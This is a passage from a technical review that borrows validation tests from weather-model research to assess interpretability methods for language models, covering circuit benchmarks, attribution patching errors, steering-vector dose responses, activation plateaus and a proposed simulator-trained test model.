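The wrong choice usually lowered accuracy only slightly when the replacement activations came from another prompt, by an average of one or two percentage points in the pretrained models. It could lower accuracy by more than ten points when the replacements were zeros.

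Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replaced signals, which give the remaining components unfamiliar inputs. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong preference in 96 of 100 selected pairs. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so it would help to know how often the same search reverses a correct preference.

In nine of their ten built networks, the circuits found by EAP-IG matched the model's answers more often on average than the known circuit did, and in the tenth they tied. In one network the figures were 99.8% for the EAP-IG circuits and 97.3% for the known one. Some of these circuits may differ from the known one only in connections that carry nothing useful, because the researchers kept every outgoing connection of each component in the known circuit. Even so, matching the model's answers on new prompts evidently doesn't identify the circuit that the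 network was trained to use.

Testing a method against a published circuit is less conclusive than testing it against a known one, because a disagreement could be an error in the method or in the published circuit. *IBCircuit* (2026) scored its method by agreement with the accepted GPT-2 circuits. The method scored higher than ACDC on the Mary-and-John task but lower on a task of comparing years.

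### Explaining the components

Finding a component is easier to score than explaining it. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used the programs behind 84 InterpBench networks to label the roles of 163 components. They then gave the circuits to AI agents, which ran their own interventions to work out what each component does. The agents used four language models, all from early 2026 or before.

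The agents chose the right one of five role labels for 67% to 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. Their written descriptions scored only 0.25 to 0.59 out of 1. The agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro described the overall task correctly in 83% of cases, but this is weak evidence that it understood the circuit, since it also saw example inputs and outputs. Failures came more often from incomplete tests and faulty code than from poor initial hypotheses.

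### Do the results carry over to trained models?

Networks built to implement a known algorithm are simpler than ordinary trained ones, so a method that works on them may still fail on a real language model. Each InterpBench network performs a single small task and is trained to suppress the influence of everything outside the circuit. GPT-2, by contrast, has backup heads that take over when others fail. The benchmark also favours algorithms that are easy to train. When Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 programs, 21 of the resulting networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour.

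The results support this concern. Information flow routes, which compares the outputs and inputs of components without intervening, did nearly as well as EAP on the known circuit but barely better than a random ranking in Qwen. Choosing circuits by faithfulness also gave the wrong one about twice as often in pretrained models, except when zeros replaced the signals. The tasks and circuits in that comparison also differed, however.

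One reply is to make the built networks messier. Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream of Tracr networks with a learned projection, so that variables had to share directions, as they seem to in language models. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary variables and stored less important ones in overlapping directions. But Gupta and colleagues point out that components that were empty before compression stay empty. They suggest training each network to run many circuits at once. Training networks to have backup heads would also be useful for testing whether a method works despite self-repair.

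Gupta and colleagues also argue that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network won't find it in a large one. This inference holds only if the artificial training didn't cause the failure. The gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect accuracy, and this may be why plain EAP did poorly. In the pretrained models above, EAP found circuits that were much more faithful than chance. A failure on a built network is therefore most convincing when it also occurs in networks built another way.

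Khan and colleagues instead tested their agents on a published addition circuit in Llama-3-8B. The agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of 10 components correctly. This setting is more realistic, but the explanations are again judged against an accepted analysis, and a model's training data may have included descriptions of such circuits.

### Lorenz-63 as a test of explanation methods

Geoscientists have long tested methods on systems much simpler than the atmosphere. Higgs and colleagues used their network trained on the Lorenz-63 equations to compare seven methods that score the importance of each input. The methods fall into three families. The first uses the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$. The second weights the gradient by the input, as in $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. The third measures each input's contribution relative to a chosen baseline, for example by averaging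 the gradient along a path from that baseline.

These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. If $f = 3x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and the input is $(0, 100)$, the gradient is $(3, 0.1)$, but the gradient multiplied elementwise by the input is $(0, 10)$. The gradient measures how much a small change in each input would change $f$, while the product measures how much each input contributes to the current value of $f$.

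Higgs and colleagues therefore calculated a separate reference for each family, using the exact sensitivities of the Lorenz equations in place of the network's gradients. The sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, leaving out one variant that fitted its family poorly, and at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. The signs agreed 90% to 100% of the time with the matching reference and still 65% to 76% with a mismatched one, so checking signs alone would have made the methods look more interchangeable than they are.

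In a network compiled with Tracr, researchers know the network's own algorithm, so a wrong answer comes from an error in the method. In the Lorenz-63 test, they know only the system that the network learned to imitate. Backpropagation gives the network's gradient exactly, so if that gradient disagrees with the equations, the error is in the network. When any other method disagrees with the equations, the error could be in the method or the network. Writing the Lorenz equations directly into a network's weights would separate these two sources of error.

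Lorenz-63 has only three variables, but geoscientists can repeat such tests on progressively harder systems, such as the simulated convection used to check emulator gradients and then a full forecast model. The reference becomes less exact as the systems get harder, since the adjoint of a forecast model only approximates the real atmosphere. Language model researchers have few test systems between a small network that runs one program and a pretrained model whose algorithm nobody knows.

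## Which weather tests could be used on language models

Several of the weather tests compare a network only with itself, so researchers can run them on any language model whose activations they can read. The other tests require a known correct response, which nobody has for most text.

| Weather test | Version for language models | Needs a reference response? | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
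| State the expected and the disconfirming result beforehand | Fix limits on an effect before running the patch | No | The explanation is wrong or incomplete |
| Vary the strength and reverse the sign | Scale a steering direction from negative to positive | No | The direction has the wrong label, or the edit damages the model |
| Compare a gradient with a real disturbance | Compare attribution patching with activation patching | No | The gradient is a poor guide to real edits |
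| Measure numerical noise | Repeat runs without an edit and at higher precision | No | The effect may be a rounding error |
| Follow a disturbance through space and time | Map an edit's effect by token and layer | No | The information takes another route |
| Move an optimised input to a second model | Optimise a prompt on one model and run it on another | No | The prompt exploits a quirk of the first model |
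| Score several signatures together | Predict several separate effects of one edit | Yes, or a detailed hypothesis | An artefact may explain the partial match |
| Give a physics-based model the same disturbance | Edit the same state in a simulator and in a model trained on its text | Yes | The model has learned the wrong dependence |

### Writing the prediction down first

Hakim and Masanam predicted how Pangu-Weather would fail. Researchers testing a language model can likewise write down beforehand which result would support an explanation and which would count against it, as Kadu and colleagues did in their preregistered test of the name-choosing circuit.

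The disconfirming result should be one that a rival explanation predicts. In the rhyme experiments, for example, if the words before the rhyme had not changed, that would have suggested that the model chose the rhyme at the last minute. A failed prediction counts against the researcher's explanation but doesn't show that the model is wrong about anything.

### Changing the strength and the sign

An edit tested at only one strength can produce the expected result by chance. Hakim and Masanam varied the strength of their hurricane seeds, and many researchers already do the equivalent in language models by multiplying a steering direction by a range of positive and negative numbers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) fits a line to the average response at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and uses its slope as a measure of steerability. It also counts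 the inputs on which steering moves the output the wrong way. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) uses a rank correlation between strength and response, which is highest whenever the response consistently increases with strength, whether in a straight line or a curve.

The effect of steering often does not change linearly or steadily with its strength. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), persona expression peaked at low to moderate strength and then declined, while the text's coherence fell throughout. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three different curves in one model. Autonomy and deference rose smoothly and then collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at medium strength, and at high strength the model settled into a new kind of output. For persistence and caution about risk, steering only suppressed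 the usual behaviour. Neither the length of the direction nor the accuracy of the probe predicted which curve occurred.

Meteorologists had reasons to expect a minimum strength for hurricanes. Nobody has similar reasons to expect a particular curve for deference, so the shape of that curve describes the model but doesn't test it. Random directions help separate a specific effect from general damage. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses ten random directions as a control for directions that represent critical personas, which should make a model less likely to flatter the user. In Gemma, the curve for these personas moved outside the band for the random directions at a strength of 1,000 and was furthest from it at 2,000.

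Comparing the effects of adding and subtracting a direction in a language model can reveal whether the direction is mislabeled. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied directions that reliably distinguish texts with a certain concept from texts without it. Adding such a direction should strengthen the concept, but in three models they found some that weakened it when added and strengthened it when subtracted. These directions also shifted later attention heads as if the concept were absent. Torop and colleagues used that shift to decide which directions to flip, without generating any text, and improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

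Even with the right label, adding and subtracting a feature can have unequal effects. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding by Lindsey that removing a sparse feature affected a model's performance significantly more than doubling it, although both edits move the activation the same distance.

### Plateaus and sensitive directions

Steering studies mostly change activations enough to alter the text, but other researchers have measured the response as the change grows from zero. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, rotated activations in GPT-2 small towards random directions while keeping their length fixed. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. When they started instead from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions changed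 as soon as the rotation began.

Real activations therefore seem to lie on plateaus. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that such regions emerge during training and become more distinct in larger models, so the architecture alone doesn't explain them. *Activation plateaus*, a post about experiments on GPT-2 Large, reports that each layer further flattens the plateaus and sharpens the boundaries between them. Freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus, while freezing the attention outputs made little difference.

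Selz and Craig could call Pangu-Weather's weak response to tiny disturbances a fault because they had a physics-based model for comparison. For a language model, nobody knows how fast a small change in an activation should grow, so a plateau, where small changes have little effect, could be useful robustness to noise or a failure to respond to something that matters.

An activation may leave the plateau sooner when pushed in some directions than in others. In their first experiments, Heimersheim and Mendel found that a push towards another real activation had more effect than a random push. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result because it may largely reflect problems with the random baseline, which *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) tried to improve. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) supports the original idea, finding that from layer 3 of GPT-2 onward,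 gradients were larger along differences between real activations than along random directions with the same covariance.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared directions with mixtures of them. They took pairs such as wealth and gender, and measured how far they had to rotate an early activation before a late one changed by a set amount. They modelled the response as

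$$R = F\big(w_1 |v_1|^p + w_2 |v_2|^p\big),$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the parts of the push along the two directions, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights, and $F$ is some function. If $p$ is 2, a mixture works as well as a pure direction, once each direction is rescaled by its own sensitivity. If $p$ is larger, the mixture needs a bigger push. The median $p$ was 2.30 for directions built from contrasting prompts and between 1.97 and 2.02 for the controls. The result for contrasting prompts held in six models.

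Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as a sign that models suppress small errors while staying sensitive to genuine features. The effect is consistent but small. An equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large as either direction does alone. For $p = 2.3$, that is only about 5% larger. They also report, tentatively, that some directions found by searching for a high $p$ don't otherwise behave like features.

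### Attribution patching

Plateaus are a problem for any gradient-based method, because the gradient there is close to zero however steep the edge is. The main such method, attribution patching (the family that includes EAP), estimates the effect of every patch at once by multiplying each gradient by the change in activation. Comparing these estimates with the measured effects of real patches is the counterpart of the tangent-linear check in weather models.

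Attribution patching's estimates often fail when tested against the real effects of interventions. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the line of best fit between estimated and real effects had an R² of only 0.27 and a slope of 0.53, which the paper describes as overestimation by a factor of two. But the slope of an ordinary least-squares line is the correlation, here 0.52, times the ratio of the two spreads, so the estimates and the real effects must have had almost the same spread. The estimates therefore tended to be too high for components with large estimates and too low for components with large real effects, rather than twice too large throughout.

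*AtP* (2024) identifies two ways attribution patching can miss an important component. Large positive and negative effects can cancel, or attention can be saturated. As an example of saturation, suppose a head gives a name the attention weight $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, and a patch changes $s$ from 6 to −6. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, a change of −0.995. The gradient at $s = 6$ is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a change of $-12 \times 0.0025 = -0.03$.

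Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series:

$$\Delta \approx \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T H \delta,$$

where $M$ is the output score, $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In the attention example, the extra term is −0.18, so the prediction improves only to −0.21. Dividing the patch into several steps and recomputing the derivatives at each one works better. The size of the extra term relative to the original estimate also serves as a warning. Here it is about 6. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were more than 50% wrong, although 64% of the warnings were false alarms.

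The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With the extra term | With the extra term, in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, Mary and John | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, facts | 53% | 51% | 49% |
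| Gemma-2 9B, facts | 61% | 57% | 57% |

The correction works well for choosing names but hardly helps with facts. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) had more success with facts in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* by measuring some effects exactly and using the errors this revealed to correct the other estimates. This works because a component tends to have a similar error on different prompts of the same task. The method reduced the error in the average effects of attention heads on factual prompts by 75% to 79%. On single prompts, where it relies on different components having errors of the same sign, it reduced the error by at most 26%.

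These errors can change which components are included in a circuit. One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest real effect on the Mary-and-John task but ranked only 27th by attribution patching. When the estimates agree with real patches, the gradient describes the model reliably. The model can still be wrong about the world, like the convection networks that Chen and colleagues studied.

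### Numerical noise

Selz and Craig traced the fast growth of differences in several emulators to rounding errors. Rounding errors could also cause a small patching effect in a language model. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. The interaction that Kadu and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small was typically 0.007 logits, and an effect of that size would disappear in a bfloat16 logit in that range.

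A researcher can measure the noise by running the same prompt twice without an edit, applying an edit of size zero, and repeating the real edit at higher precision. Some studies already take such precautions. Zhang and colleagues, for example, computed their exact effects in 32-bit precision. Generated text needs particular care because a rounding error can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, and with it the rest of the text.

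### Where an effect spreads

In a weather emulator, a distant response to a local change is a sign of error if it appears sooner than a physical signal could have arrived. Most language models have no similar limit on how fast information travels, because attention can carry it to any later token in a single layer. Their design does prevent a change to one token from affecting earlier tokens, but because this is built in, it isn't evidence of learning.

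An experimenter can measure how much an edit changes the activations at each later token and layer, then compare those changes with the route that a proposed circuit implies. Kumaran and colleagues did part of this when they blocked attention to find out how confidence reaches the final token. If an effect appears at an earlier layer than the proposed route allows, the circuit is incomplete. Repeating the measurement on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the pattern comes from the architecture.

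### Moving an intervention to another model

Vonich and Hakim optimised starting states using GraphCast, then checked them by running Pangu-Weather from the same states. This kind of test is even easier with prompts, because any language model can take the same text as input. A researcher could optimise a prompt's wording on one model and count how often it has the same effect on another.

Directions in activation space are harder to transfer between models, because two models share no coordinates and may not even have the same number of activations. Someone would have to train a translation between them, and a sufficiently flexible translation could produce the effect by itself. Maar and colleagues repeated their rhyme experiment in 23 models but computed new directions in each, so their results show how widely the method works but don't test whether a direction from one model means the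 same thing in another.

As with two emulators trained on ERA5, a successful transfer is weaker evidence if the models learned from much of the same text.

### Several signatures together

Selz and Craig scored GraphCast on six characteristics of the butterfly effect. Its growth rate alone looked fairly realistic, but it failed when they considered all six. Researchers could test claims about language models in a similar way. If a direction represents a model's confidence in its answer, as claimed, strengthening it should raise the stated confidence, leave the answer unchanged, make the model less likely to accept a false correction, and have no effect at the next token. General damage to the model might produce one or two of these effects but is unlikely to produce all four.

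Kumaran and colleagues have already tested the effect on stated confidence and the control at the next token. The other two are proposed additions. Even with them, the language-model test would lack one advantage of the weather test, in which a physics-based model supplied a value for each characteristic. The hypothesis about confidence predicts only whether each measure should rise or fall.

### What language lacks

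Stricter tests are difficult mainly because language as a whole has no equations of motion from which to compute a reference response. Tokens are also discrete, so a researcher can't change a text by an arbitrarily small amount, as a meteorologist can by warming the air by 0.01 K. A researcher can move the numbers that represent "Paris" a hundredth of the way towards those for "Rome", but the result corresponds to no text, so nobody can say what should follow it.

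Activations have no agreed physical scale either. A kelvin means the same thing in every weather model, but steering strengths of 1,000 in one language model and 1.5 in another aren't comparable. In many parts of a network, one could multiply an activation by ten and divide the weights applied to it by ten without changing the output. Researchers therefore compare an edit with the natural variation in activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, for example, gives the average distance between two real activations at layer 6 as about 82. This comparison helps them judge whether an edit is unusually large, but it doesn't convert the edit into a real-world quantity.

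Some text has fixed answers. The numbers in a sum determine the total, a program determines its output, and a set of rules can determine a decision. In these cases, a researcher can edit the text and calculate the correct response. Elsewhere, researchers have to rely on indirect checks like those Chen and colleagues used for El Niño.

### Edited checklists with one right answer

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, used such rules to test whether models follow their own intermediate work. A model first wrote a structure, such as a checklist, and then a decision. In all four tasks, a fixed rule turned the structure into the decision:

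- In chemistry grading, the points for each item of a rubric determine the grade.
- In fact-checking, the answers to a list of questions determine the verdict.
- In table checking, a query determines whether a statement about a table is true.
- In code prediction, a step-by-step trace of the variables determines a program's output.

The researchers edited the structure, kept the original input, and asked each of 12 open models to decide again. The largest model had 235 billion parameters. The table shows how often the decision followed from the structure, averaged over the models.

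| Task | Before the edit | After the edit | Both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Fact-checking | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Table checking | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Code prediction | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues emphasise the difference between the first and last columns. They conclude that the structures influence models' decisions but don't reliably determine them. But part of this difference would appear in any model that makes mistakes. A model that always used the structure but applied the rule correctly 80% of the time, with random errors, would be correct in 80% of cases before the edit, 80% after it, and 64% both before and after. It is fairer to compare the scores before and after the edit. These differ little in chemistry and by about 15 points in fact-checking and code prediction, while in table checking the score rises after the edit.

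Code prediction in Qwen3-235B is the clearest failure. The model's answers matched its own traces 74% of the time and the edited traces 17% of the time. A capable model can work out the output from the program itself, and that output is still correct because the edit changed only the trace. The rule determines the right response for a model that is supposed to follow the trace, but a model that is supposed to predict what the program does does better to ignore a false trace.

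Telling the models to trust the edited structure gave inconsistent results. For Qwen3-8B, the strongest instructions raised the share of cases correct both times from 52% to 63% in chemistry, lowered it from 31% to 21% in fact-checking, and left it at 30% in code prediction. Further training on examples that followed the edits raised the share to 73% in chemistry. In fact-checking, it left the share at 29%, close to the original 31%, even though accuracy on the task rose from 63% to 92%.

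When the models could pass the structure to an external tool that applied the rule, the gap between the first and last columns mostly fell below 3 points. Somov and colleagues conclude that the models had largely struggled to apply the rule, except in code prediction, where they think capable models had bypassed the trace. But the result fits both explanations, because a model that only has to copy the structure can neither misapply the rule nor bypass the trace. A better test would give the model the edited structure without the original input, because a model that then applied the rule correctly had been bypassing the trace.

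The models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. The choice of cases may partly explain this difference, since the researchers could correct a structure only where the model had got it wrong, and those cases were probably harder.

### Proposal: a language model trained on simulated rooms

A fixed rule determines the right decision but not how much each probability should change. A simulator that generates text could provide both. The design proposed below is modelled on the convection experiment by Chen and colleagues.

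The simulator describes a kitchen and a hall. After an hour, the kitchen's temperature is

$$K' = K + \tfrac{1}{4}(H - K) + 1 + \varepsilon,$$

where $K$ and $H$ are the starting temperatures of the kitchen and the hall. A heater adds 1 degree, and $\varepsilon$ is a random draught of −1, 0 or 1 degree with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. Each passage of text states both starting temperatures and then the kitchen's temperature an hour later. A small language model trains on these passages alone.

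Suppose that in every training passage the hall is 4 degrees cooler than the kitchen. Then $K' = K + \varepsilon$, and a model can predict perfectly by learning that the kitchen stays about the same. To test the model, the researcher starts with the kitchen at 20 and the hall at 16, then raises the hall to 20. In the simulator, this changes the probabilities of the readings 19, 20, 21 and 22 from (¼, ½, ¼, 0) to (0, ¼, ½, ¼). The reference response $r$ is the difference, (−¼, −¼, ¼, ¼). The researcher can compare $r$ with the change in the model's probabilities after the same edit, using the relative error $E$ and the cosine similarity $C$ from the convection experiment.

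| Model's response | Change in the average reading | Error $E$ | Cosine similarity $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Halfway between the old and the correct prediction | +0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Twice the correct shift | +2 | 1 | 0.79 |
| None | 0 | 1 | Undefined |
| Opposite shift | −1 | 1.58 | −0.25 |

A model that ignores the hall and one that doubles its effect both have an error of 1, so the researcher should also report the change in the average reading. The cosine for the opposite shift is only −0.25 because the measure treats "20" and "21" as unrelated words.

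The researcher would edit the hall's temperature in both the text and the model's activations. Changing "16" to "20" in the text tests whether the model has learned how the hall affects the kitchen. Changing the activations along a direction found by a probe tests whether that direction encodes the hall's temperature. If only the text edit gives the correct response, the probe has found the wrong direction. If the text edit gives the wrong response, the model has learned the wrong dependence. Training a second copy of the model on passages in which the hall's temperature varies independently would show whether the training data caused the mistake.

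Researchers can also make the activation edits as small as they like, which they can't do with discrete tokens, so they can compare gradients with finite edits. The result would apply only to a small model and two rooms. To get closer to ordinary language models, they could add rooms, vary the wording and mix the passages into normal training text, checking at each stage whether the responses are still correct.
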